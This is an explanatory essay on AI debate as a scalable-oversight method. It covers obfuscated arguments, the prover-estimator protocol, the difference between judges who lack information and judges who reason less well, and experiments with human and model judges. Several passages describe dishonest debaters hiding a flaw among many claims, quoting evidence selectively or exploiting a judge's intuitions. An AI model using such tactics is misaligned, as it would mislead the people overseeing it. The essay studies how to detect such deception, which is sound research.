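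*Debate update* describes how a liar can defend a false answer F. The liar picks a related statement A that sounds like something an honest debater would say and that both sides consider about equally likely to be true or false. The liar then claims that A is true and that A implies F. One of these claims must be false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. The honest debater knows there is a mistake but not which claim is wrong.

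The liar then defends each of the two claims with another pair built in the same way. In the version that *Debate update* works out in formal logic, one of the four new claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 claims is false, so an honest debater who has to point to the flaw can only guess.

The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can also say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Suppose the judge checks 20 of the 1,024 claims at random. All 20 will be correct if the argument is honest, but they will also be correct about 98% of the time if it is dishonest, so passing the check is almost no evidence of honesty.

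An honest debater might say that its opponent would have found any real mistake. That helps only if the judge has a reason to believe it. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach is clean and another will become messy, but be unable to justify this to a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied, but according to a reply below the post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The evidence that the problem is common therefore comes from a small group working on one kind of question.

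If the problem is common, the theoretical case for debate becomes much weaker. The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate update* concludes that if they are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers in the class MA. These are roughly the answers a debater could support with a complete written argument of manageable length, which the judge could check with the help of random choices. The original hope was that debate could establish answers whose full arguments are far too long to write down.

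The digit game omits this problem because its liar presents no chain of steps in which to hide a mistake. Even in the cat-or-dog game, a player who can see the photograph usually recognises a false description immediately. An experimenter could show the agents a picture of a 617-digit number and ask whether it has a factor in a certain range, but the difficulty would then come from arithmetic, and seeing every pixel would not help the judge answer.

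### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocol so that an honest critic doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable they are. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes. The more Bob's estimate favours her answer, the more Alice earns on average from a small initial reward.
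2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. A random draw labels each subclaim true or false according to Bob's probabilities, and the rules determine what the labels imply for the question. Alice gains on average if the result departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it departs in the other direction.
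5. Alice selects one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for higher stakes. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither agent knows which. In the older form of debate, Bob would have to choose a part to attack and would probably choose a true one. Now he can say that each part is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his view that the whole claim is false. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, so to win much she has to find a part about which he is badly wrong. She will probably select a true one, for which his 90% estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to at most one point, so she gains very little.

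Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover, even one whose argument is obfuscated, there is an estimator that uses limited computation beyond hers and prevents her from gaining much by dishonesty. An honest prover can also do well against any estimator, but only under further assumptions. She must be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument, and the person who judges the last round must get its simple facts right. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. In the earlier example of a drug that two thirds of the studies support, ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion.

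An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. The July 2026 version corrects the error by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

The theorems also imply a way to check, without an answer key, whether training has worked. If the prover answers correctly and her arguments are stable, her average payoff should exceed a known threshold, so a payoff below it means training has failed. But the check is reliable only if the estimator has learned to respond well to the prover. A poorly trained estimator could let a dishonest prover get an equally high payoff.

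The guarantees may require a lot of computation. In the proof, the estimator's computation grows with 8^q, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. It also grows with the square of the precision required. With three levels of subclaims and ρ = 4, the threshold for an honest prover is 1/256 of a point. Limiting a dishonest prover's extra gains to a tenth of that multiplies the computation by about 6.6 million. These figures are upper bounds, so a trained estimator might need much less.

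The assumption that an honest prover can answer all her own subclaims may be the hardest to satisfy. According to *Debate update*, experts often know an answer through concepts learned from experience, while the only argument a layperson could follow is so long that even the expert could not find a mistake in it. A physicist who was right about the ice cube but could not break her reasons into steps she could defend might lose this debate, as a bluffing physicist would.

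## A judge who knows less in place of a judge who reasons less well

Premise 3 comes from the 2018 proposal, in which Irving and colleagues replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". They meant this replacement to apply beyond pixel tasks, since in their suggested Wikipedia game the page hidden from the judge also stands in for capabilities the judge lacks. To decide whether the replacement is sound, we first need to say exactly what each kind of judge lacks.

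### Two gaps

Let x be all the material relevant to a question and y the correct answer, which x fully determines. The agents have x and can work out y.

Under a knowledge gap, the judge sees only part of x, written x_S, but can compute anything that follows from it. Its best verdict is the answer y with the highest probability P(y | x_S), and further computation cannot improve on that.

Under an ability gap, the judge sees all of x but can use only a limited set R of procedures for reaching a verdict, such as those a person can finish in an hour. Its best accuracy without help is the maximum of P(r(x) = y) over all r in R, and showing it x again does not raise this maximum.

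Suppose two judges must decide whether a number is prime, and the number is equally likely to be any of the ten in the series 8,001, 8,011, 8,021 and so on up to 8,091. The perfect reasoner can do any arithmetic but cannot see the third digit. The weak reasoner sees the whole number and can multiply, but has no time to search for factors. Only two of the ten numbers are prime, so without help both judges do best by always answering "not prime", which is right 80% of the time. The table shows their accuracy after an honest agent has helped them.

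| What the agent provides | Perfect reasoner, one digit missing | Weak reasoner, all digits visible |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 80% | 80% |
| the missing digit | 100% | 80% |
| factors for every number in the series that has any | 80% | 100% |

The list of factors includes entries such as 8,051 = 83 × 97 and leaves out only the primes 8,011 and 8,081. The perfect reasoner could have written this list unaided but still doesn't know which number is the right one. The weak reasoner looks up the number and multiplies the factors listed for it. If the list is complete, a number that is not on it must be prime.

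The 2018 paper's theorem about debate concerns a judge with limited reasoning, but its experiment uses a judge with limited information. In the theorem, the judge H receives the whole question and is limited only by having to finish in polynomial time. With unlimited reasoning, it could settle every question in PSPACE without the agents. In the digit game, the judge is limited mainly by the missing pixels, since an ordinary small network reads whole digits almost without error.

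Most human judges face both an ability gap and a knowledge gap. Irving and colleagues hoped to learn from debates between people in which the experts have much more time than the judge, more information, or expertise the judge lacks. Extra time creates an ability gap, and extra information creates a knowledge gap. Expertise usually creates both, because an expert has learned facts and practised using them.

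### What the two judges have in common

The best reason to accept the substitution is that both judges depend on what the agents choose to show them. A mathematician who has a 300-page proof and one hour to check it can read perhaps ten pages with care, and the agents will influence which ten. A perfect reasoner who is allowed to see only ten pages is in a similar position.

Irving and colleagues describe a case in which limited ability directly narrows a judge's view. They imagine a debate of 100 statements, judged by a person who can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. The judge has the full transcript but limited working memory, so at any moment the effect is much the same as if the other 97 statements were missing. In theory, this judge is as powerful as one who can follow the whole debate, provided that no single statement is too long, but Irving and colleagues suspect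 that real people would make more mistakes this way.

Both judges can also be misled by a true but selective account. Suppose a liar shows three flawless pages of a proof that fails on a fourth. Neither the hurried mathematician nor the perfect reasoner can find the error from those three pages, and an opponent who shows the fourth helps them both. If debate works mainly by correcting one-sided evidence, an experiment with a picture game could show this as well as one with a real proof.

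A more ambitious defence is that an ability gap is a kind of knowledge gap. The weak reasoner doesn't know that 8,051 isn't prime. That fact could be listed with the missing digit among the things the agents know and the judge doesn't, and a sensible judge would assign it a probability in the same way. Standard logics of knowledge obscure this possibility because they assume that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Without that assumption, a consequence that nobody has pointed out seems very similar to a hidden pixel.

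For some target problems the substitution needs no defence, because the material really is too large to show anyone. If an AI agent leaves ten million lines of records, each easy to read, the supervisor has a real knowledge gap. A picture that the judge can see only in part is a small version of that problem.

### What an argument adds

The two judges differ most in what they gain from arguments. Let *a* be an argument that an agent derives entirely from the evidence the judge already has. For a perfect reasoner,

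P(y | x_S, a) = P(y | x_S),

because this judge could have constructed *a* without help. A weak reasoner can use the argument as a further input, and some procedure r(x, a) may do better than every procedure that uses x alone. The argument contains no new information about the question, but it saves the judge work that the judge could not have done.

An agent that has seen the whole picture can also tell the judge about parts that are still hidden, as when Alice says that a certain pixel is green. Such a report can help a perfect reasoner by supplying a fact. So can an opponent who reveals evidence that a liar left out. But a perfect reasoner cannot benefit from an opponent's reasoning about evidence everyone has already seen. The complexity argument relies on that reasoning, so a gain in accuracy for a perfect reasoner is no evidence that the mechanism in the theorem is operating.

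Treating a consequence the judge can't work out as a fact it hasn't been shown fails for a related reason. The rules of a game can guarantee that a revealed pixel is genuine. But when an agent announces that a proof contains an error, the judge has to see for itself that the error follows from what is on the page, and this may take the ability it lacks. In the prime number example the difficulty is small, because a person who could never have found 83 and 97 can multiply them, but many consequences can't be checked so quickly.

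A knowledge gap also closes once the agents have shown everything relevant, because a judge who reasons perfectly then knows as much as they do and will reach the right answer. Picture games prevent this by limiting the number of pixels shown. An ability gap needs no such limit, because it can remain after the judge has seen everything. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier studies were especially likely to find no benefit from debate when the judge had all the information.

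A weak reasoner may also give the wrong weight to evidence it has seen. A perfect reasoner who learns that a witness was drunk will lower its confidence in the testimony by the right amount. A weaker judge may ignore the fact or dismiss everything the witness said, including the parts a camera confirms. The digit judge, trained on random pixels, also misjudges the weight of evidence, but it does so because the evidence is unfamiliar, whereas a person may be unable to follow what the evidence implies.

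Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call a knowledge gap "a poor proxy" for an ability gap. They argue that people can spot a contradiction more easily than they can make up for knowing nothing about a field, and that even a well-informed judge may fall for a sophisticated lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recommends experiments in which the debaters surpass the judges in several capabilities, such as logic, creativity and factual knowledge, because superhuman AI systems would probably surpass humans in all of them. Its own evidence for such a gap is the judges' lack of expertise, the models' benchmark scores, and the judges' accuracy before the debate, but it still calls the resulting gap an imperfect proxy.

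These differences could make a picture game understate how well oversight works, because the game leaves out the help that arguments give a weak reasoner, or overstate it, because the judge doesn't have to follow an argument.

### A story, a chess position and a proof

Suppose a judge has read all but one page of a detective story and must say who took a letter. Two agents, one honest and one lying, have read the whole story and may quote from the missing page. The liar accurately quotes a sentence that puts Clara at the desk at noon. The honest agent quotes the next sentence, in which Henry slips the letter into his coat. The judge now knows the answer, and neither agent had to explain anything.

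The case for the substitution is strong here because a picture game has the same structure, except that the judge sees pixels instead of quotations. The case is weaker for a question like why Henry took the letter. The answer may depend on hints scattered through the book, which even a reader who has every page may fail to connect. Hiding the text certainly creates a gap in knowledge, but the questions about it may also introduce a gap in reasoning ability.

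Suppose a novice who knows the rules of chess sees a full position, is told whose turn it is, and must say whether White can force a win. The novice has all the information needed, and a perfect reasoner could work out the answer from it. With about 30 legal moves per turn, three moves by each side allow some 729 million sequences, too many for the novice to check.

Revealing moves can help the novice a great deal, but revealing pieces is useless because the novice can already see them. In one well-known pattern, White places the queen next to the black king, Black's only legal reply is to capture the queen with a rook, and a white knight then gives checkmate because the king's own pieces block its escape. A novice who would never have found this sequence can confirm it in a minute. Without help, the novice would probably notice only that White is about to lose the queen, give that fact too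 much weight, and conclude that Black is winning.

When the advantage takes forty moves to turn into a win, no short sequence of moves can prove it. The agents could still play the game out, and the novice could see who won, as in the earlier Go example, but might not know which moves were mistakes. The finished game is therefore good evidence about the original position only if both sides played well. A single agent choosing the moves for both sides could make a lost position look won by giving the other side poor replies, which an opponent that chooses its own replies prevents.

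In chess, the opponent's moves replace a calculation that the judge cannot do, which is the role that theory assigns to debate. If the game instead had hidden squares and a perfect judge, debate would not play this role. The agents would compete over which squares to reveal, and the judge would calculate every sequence of moves on its own.

Someone who is not a mathematician lacks both the knowledge and the reasoning skill to judge a long proof. An agent can supply missing information, such as the definition of a term. But definitions depend on other definitions, and a person who has read them all may still not see why a particular step is invalid. Irving and colleagues add a harder case, in which an argument depends on a method of reasoning that the judge doesn't have. They use probability as a comparison. If a judge doesn't understand how to combine uncertain evidence, an agent must convince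 the judge that the method is sound before using it, and this might be impossible.

The substitution captures part of what happens with the proof. An honest agent that names the one false step reduces 300 pages to a single line, much as an agent in the digit game reduces a picture to a few useful pixels. A picture game can test whether agents choose what to show in a way that favours the truth, but not how well the judge reasons about the line. If the proof is in Lean, a computer can check that line, so the judge doesn't need to. Otherwise the verdict may depend on the gap in reasoning ability that the experiment left out.

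### Capability as a single score

In their mathematical model, Jiang and colleagues place every judge and adviser on a single scale of capability, κ, which starts at 0. A judge or adviser with capability κ has accuracy f(κ) without help, where f is an increasing function. Two advisers disagree, and one of them has the right answer. The judge must be less capable than at least one of the advisers.

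After reading the discussion h, a judge with capability κ chooses the right answer of the two with probability q(κ, h). For every discussion, q never falls as κ rises. The least capable judge, with κ = 0, does no better than chance (q = 1/2), and q stays close to 1/2 for judges just above that level.

If this model were right, the substitution would be harmless, because a judge who lacks facts and a judge who lacks skill would react the same way to any discussion as long as they were equally accurate without help. An experimenter could hide just enough of the picture to match a human judge's accuracy on real questions and ignore why the errors occur. The model therefore cannot represent Jiang and colleagues' own objection that a knowledge gap is a poor proxy.

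In the prime number example, the perfect reasoner with a missing digit and the weak reasoner with the whole number are both right 80% of the time, so they have the same κ. But being told the missing digit helps only the perfect reasoner, and being given the list of factors helps only the weak one. No single number can describe both judges, even if their scores differ, because the judge with the higher score would have to do at least as well after every discussion, and each of these judges does better than the other after one of the two kinds of help.

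Jiang and colleagues use their model to prove that consultation is guaranteed to help only if at least one adviser is more capable than the judge. The proof works through only the case in which both advisers have a capability of 0. The result also depends on a broad meaning of "capable". If capability is measured by accuracy, a witness who saw a robbery is more capable than a detective who did not, although the detective reasons better.

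Jiang and colleagues also prove that, for a sufficiently weak judge, debate does worse than a protocol in which the advisers look for the truth together and may change their minds. Under debate, the judge is right about half the time. Under the cooperative protocol, the judge's accuracy is at least about 1 − 8β, where β measures how badly the advisers' confidence matches their choices. It is the mean squared difference between an adviser's confidence in the right answer and its final choice, scored as 1 if it chooses that answer and 0 if not. The guarantee is better than a coin toss only if β is below 1/16. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably.

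The pessimistic result for debate depends on the assumption that the weakest judge decides at random, which doesn't fit a knowledge gap. Before any pixel appears, the digit judge can only guess, so its capability is at the bottom of the scale. The assumption then implies that it will choose at random between the two named digits, whatever the agents reveal. But with precommitment, the honest agent in the 2018 experiment beat every lie on most pictures. Measuring the judge's capability on whole pictures instead would make it almost as capable as the agents, leaving no gap to study.

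A coin toss fairly describes only a judge who can't follow any part of the discussion. A novice who can't find a checkmate may still be able to follow one, and debate is attractive because checking can be easier than solving. If real supervisors can't follow any of the discussion, a picture game will make debate look far better than it is.

### Capability as the distinctions a judge can draw

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes an evaluator by the inputs it cannot tell apart. Let P(s) be what the evaluator perceives when it receives an input s. Two inputs s and s′ belong to the same cell if P(s) = P(s′). Anything the evaluator computes from its perception, including its verdict, must be the same for every input in a cell.

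In one of Mahran's examples, each worked solution to a problem has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, so there are 20 kinds of solution. A judge who looks only at the final answer can sort them into ten groups, each containing one valid kind and one flawed kind. No marking scheme that uses only the final answer can separate the two, however detailed it is. If another observer reads only the reasoning, the two observers together can distinguish all 20 kinds.

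This gives the substitution some formal support. The judge in the example may have the complete solution and still respond only to its last line, perhaps because the judge can't understand the rest. The verdict is the same whether the judge can't see the reasoning or sees it and learns nothing from it.

Mahran proves that, under either gap, an evaluator who cannot tell two inputs apart gets at least one of them wrong if no answer is correct for both. Suppose the judge sees the same six pixels, with the same brightness, for a 5 and an 8. The judge must name the same digit for both, so at least one verdict is false. A layperson who sees no difference between a valid proof and a flawed one must also misjudge at least one of them. A picture game can therefore illustrate errors that occur because the judge cannot tell two cases apart.

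Mahran stresses that distinguishing inputs is necessary for competence but not sufficient, so the theory does not support inferring that a judge who can tell cases apart will judge them correctly. A system that can copy its inputs can tell them all apart, even if it understands none of them. In the prime number example, the weak reasoner can read out all ten numbers, so each number has its own cell, but without help it still misjudges both primes. The perfect reasoner puts all ten numbers in one cell because it can't see the digit that separates them.

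The difference matters because Mahran lets an evaluator respond to its perceptions in any mathematically possible way, whether or not it could compute the response. An evaluator in this theory is therefore a perfect reasoner with a restricted view, which is how a judge under a knowledge gap is defined. An argument can still affect the evaluator, since a proof with an explanation attached is a new input and may fall into a different cell from the proof alone. But the theory doesn't predict whether a layperson who notices the explanation will understand it. Mahran notes that debate aims at verdicts requiring distinctions the judge can't draw unaided, and that the main result doesn't model two agents arguing against each other.

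## Experiments that separate the judge's knowledge from its ability

If premise 3 is true, debate should help weak reasoners who see all the material about as reliably as it helps strong reasoners who see only part of it. Researchers can test this with language models, because the same models can debate a story hidden from the judge in one experiment and a logic problem the judge can fully see in the next. Debate has usually helped judges who could not see the material, but it has helped some judges who could see it and made others worse.

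### Stories that the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes a reading test that closely resembles a hidden-picture task. A human judge sees a question about a science fiction story and two possible answers, but never the story. Two debaters who have the story each argue for a different answer. Most of the 19 participants were from New York University's debate team. In each round, each debater may write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marks as genuine. The average story has 27,700 characters, so one round reveals at most 1.8% of it. The judge decides when to stop and receives a small penalty for each extra round, which discourages debates long enough to reveal the whole story.

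The quotations are like the pixels in the digit game. A debater can choose a misleading one but can't alter it, and the judge sees only a small fraction of the story. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge helps little, and in 91% of debates the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues also left out questions that a sentence or two would settle. Similarly, a single pixel rarely settles which digit a picture shows. The main difference from the digit game is that debaters add their own claims to the quotations, and the software does not check those claims.

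Each consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time and could write and quote twice as much per round as a single debater. The table shows judge accuracy, with the number of sessions in brackets.

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| people | 84% (154) | 74% (96) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87) | 80% (76) |

With human debaters, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate under debate than under consultancy, even though they saw less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so the judge needs less direct evidence. However, the difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant, and the two conditions were not run side by side. Debates began in February 2023, but the team developed consultancy only in June, when the group of debaters had already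 changed.

Debate showed no advantage with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time.

This experiment hides the text from the judge, but it doesn't isolate a knowledge gap, because human judges are not perfect reasoners. Michael and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts, roughly 25 under each protocol, and allowed each to have several causes. Under consultancy, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the errors. Under debate, an opponent could supply that evidence, but the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the errors, and the liar exploited a mistaken intuition in 29%. Debate seems to have closed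 much of the knowledge gap and left reasoning errors behind, although the honest debater had also failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debate errors.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and both models and people as judges. They found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help, and that their accuracy improved as the debaters became more persuasive. Fleming's small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, separates knowledge from ability unusually cleanly. It used GPT-4 Turbo in every role on 40 questions, so the debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had read the story the questions were about.

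| What the judge had | Correct answers out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| only the question and the two answers | 16 | 40% |
| a consultant defending the wrong answer | 13 | 32.5% |
| a consultant defending the right answer | 39 | 97.5% |
| a debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| a debate in which the judge could ask questions | 30 | 75% |
| the story itself | 34 | 85% |

Consultancy scored 65%, averaged over right and wrong advice. (Fleming gives 57.5%, but the counts add up to 52 correct out of 80.) With debate, the judge scored within one question of what it scored when it could read the story, so debate closed nearly the whole gap. With 40 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but a rise from 16 to 33 is too large to be chance.

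Two results from Khan and colleagues suggest that the judge benefits mostly from seeing the revealed text, not from the arguments about it. More rounds did not help the judge, and quotations alone produced better verdicts than quotations with arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note both results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and conclude that pointing out an opponent's mistakes may bring no advantage in this task. If so, the language models were playing a game much like the digit game, and their success is weak evidence about whether an opponent's reasoning would help a judge who already has the text.

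### Three kinds of task in one study

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind is still valuable because it varied the gap within one experiment, although GPT-3.5 and the first Gemini models are now several generations old. It used 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced every question to one right and one wrong answer. In the main comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater or consultant. The judges, from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro (about equally good), and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

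The tasks formed three groups:

- In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. The articles were science fiction stories, Wikipedia pages, or experts' explanations of hard science questions. As before, a program checked the quotations.
- In five text tasks, nothing was hidden. They covered school mathematics, formal logic, exam questions from many subjects, common misconceptions, and the same hard science questions without the explanations.
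- In one task, the questions came with pictures, and the judge saw the pictures too.

The debates in the main comparison had three rounds, and both debaters wrote simultaneously in each. In consultancy, the model argued once for each answer to every question. The judge also answered alone, which is the most important comparison here, because a judge who does as well without the agents gains nothing from them. The table reports direction and statistical significance because Kenton and colleagues plot the accuracies and discuss them in those terms.

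| | Hidden article | Text with nothing hidden | Picture that everyone sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate compared with consultancy | better | better | better |
| Debate compared with the judge alone: Gemma 7B | no better | worse | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better | not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no clear difference | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse | no clear difference |

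The first row is weak evidence that debate works under either kind of gap because, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argued, consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant defends a falsehood in half the sessions. The other rows show a clear difference between the groups. Three of the four judges did better with a debate than alone when the article was hidden, but only GPT-3.5 did when nothing was hidden, and the two judges at the extremes did worse.

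Kenton and colleagues discount those extremes. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from any protocol, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability between judge and debaters. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judges most like a human supervisor, and for them the benefit was small or absent. Every judge, including the weakest, did best when it could read the hidden article and answer directly.

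A judge that can see the whole problem can still reason badly about it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 of the strongest judge's failed debates from the logic task, which gives a list of invented facts and rules and asks what follows from them. In 11 of the 12, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the liar's argument, but the judge didn't use this. Such errors can't occur in a picture task where the judge sees only six pixels but reasons perfectly about them.

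Even when the article is hidden from the judge, judging can require some reasoning. One debate was about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. According to the article, the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct and another duct join. The liar quoted this and concluded that the cystic duct was part of the common bile duct and therefore essentially the same thing. The honest debater quoted the same sentence to show that they were different. The judge had all the evidence it needed but still had to work out which conclusion followed.

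The group with pictures can't serve as a test of picture games. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge that could process images, so the judge had the same picture and the same ability as the debaters, which left no gap in knowledge or ability. Consultancy did worse than debate, but the study describes consultancy's disadvantage as significant in its main text and the difference between the two as not significant in its appendix. Debate did not clearly improve on the judge alone. This result suggests that adding a picture to a question is not enough to make debate useful. In a picture game, the benefit depends on hiding most of the picture from the judge.

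The hard science questions come closest to a controlled comparison, since they appear both with and without a hidden explanation. But the explanation also changes the information the debaters have. Without it, Gemini 1.5 Pro has to work out the chemistry or physics and may get it wrong, in which case the debater on the honest side may have no good argument.

Another result fits the idea that the two kinds of judge respond differently. In separate one-round debates, Kenton and colleagues ranked five debaters, some of them weaker models, by how often they persuaded the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the judge couldn't see the article, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. When it could see the text, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and its accuracy changed less. Their explanation is that a judge who can't see the article depends on the debaters for information, while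 one who can see the problem may form its own opinion.

The comparison between protocols also changes when an agent chooses which answer to defend. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% with visible text and 71% with pictures. On the hidden-article questions, judges were more accurate with a single consultant than with a debate, because they mostly believed the consultant and the consultant was mostly right. Debate was much better on questions where the agent had chosen wrongly. Those cases matter most in training, where approving a wrong answer rewards it, but they have little effect on overall accuracy.

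These results all came from models that had not been trained in debate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges had much more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, which would put debate at a disadvantage against direct answering. Training the judge on debates might therefore change the result.

### Visible code and the critic's first message

More recent models give a better result on problems the judge can see in full. In the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one model writes a computer program or solves a logic puzzle, and a weaker model sees the whole problem and answer and judges whether the answer is correct. Under consultancy, the first model defends its answer alone. Under debate, a second copy of the first model acts as a critic, deciding for itself whether the answer is right and arguing accordingly.

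The experiments measured performance with macro-F1, because a judge that approves everything can have high accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". The score for "incorrect", for example, combines the share of rejected answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. If 80% of the answers are right and the judge approves them all, its accuracy is 80% but its macro-F1 is only about 44%.

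| Debater / judge | Task | Share solved alone, debater / judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy | Correct verdicts under debate in which the judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | logic | 61% / 29% | 15.7 points | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 63% / 13% | 14.0 points | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 points | 98% |
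| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 points | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points | 53% |

The size of the ability gap between critic and judge doesn't explain which judges benefited from debate. In both the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, the critic and judge differ by nine points in how many problems they can solve, but debate raised one judge's score by 14 points and the other's by almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that the gain depended instead on whether the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could when it saw only the problem and the answer. They say this explains their five pairs well but is not a general law.

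Picture games and hidden stories automatically give the debaters an advantage over the judge. An agent that has seen the whole digit will almost always classify it better than a judge who sees six pixels, and a debater who has read the story has the same kind of advantage. When the judge can see all the material, the critic may be no better than the judge, in which case debate can't help the judge. Experiments that hide the material can't reveal this failure.

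One successful case shows what a useful argument adds when nothing is hidden from the judge. The program had to construct a tree, a branching diagram in which each point has a subtree consisting of itself and everything below it. The tree had to have n points and subtree sizes that added up to s. The program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n. But the smallest possible sum is n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other points are attached directly to the top one. With three points, the minimum is 5, so the program wrongly treated a request for 3 as possible.

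On its own, the judge tested the sample cases, found no fault and approved the program. When the critic stated the minimum and gave a failing case, the judge derived the minimum itself, traced the case and rejected the program. Without revealing any hidden material, the critic had found a consequence that the judge could check but had not thought of, which is help that a perfect reasoner would never need.

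In one failed case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result for n = 0. The judge replied that the program treated zero as a special case, but reading the code would have shown that it didn't. Elasky and colleagues say such judges summarise criticism as if it were testimony instead of checking it.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. For the three pairs that improved, removing all later replies made no measurable difference, and the verdicts with and without those replies agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. This result supports having a second agent look for errors in visible work, but it doesn't support the longer exchanges that debate is supposed to use to reduce a huge argument to one small dispute. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether later replies would matter if the models were trained to debate.

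The size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table. For the larger Qwen pair, the gain was smaller but still significant when the judge received a simpler instruction, because part of the original difference came from an unusually poor result under consultancy. The gain was also measured on tasks where a wrong step usually produces a wrong answer. In pilot debates on mathematics, models often reached the correct answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could point out a real error and lead the judge to reject a correct answer.

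### People and models on unfamiliar science

Human judges may not behave like weaker models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, compares the two on 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair was about US policy towards supersonic airliners in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair in three short turns. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

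This experiment tested five procedures on 507 people. Those who answered the same question before and after reading a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, while those who read a session with a consultant instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Only the first change is statistically significant, but the comparison is weaker than this suggests because the debate group happened to start 10 points lower and so had more errors to correct. Its final accuracy was about nine points higher than the consultancy group's. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and a difference that size could easily arise by chance in groups that small.

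The results for models also need careful interpretation, because most models started with far more correct answers than the people did. The next table shows judges who were not told to hold a particular belief. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the change in the number of errors.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 41.3% | 57.6% | −28% |
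| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | +43% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B are statistically significant. But by this measure GPT-5.2 corrected a larger share of its errors than the people did, although its accuracy rose by only about a third as many points. The title's contrast between people and weaker models is therefore too simple. The table does support the claim that the judge's quality matters a great deal. A debate that helps one judge can badly mislead another, as it did Gemma, whose accuracy fell from 72% to roughly chance.

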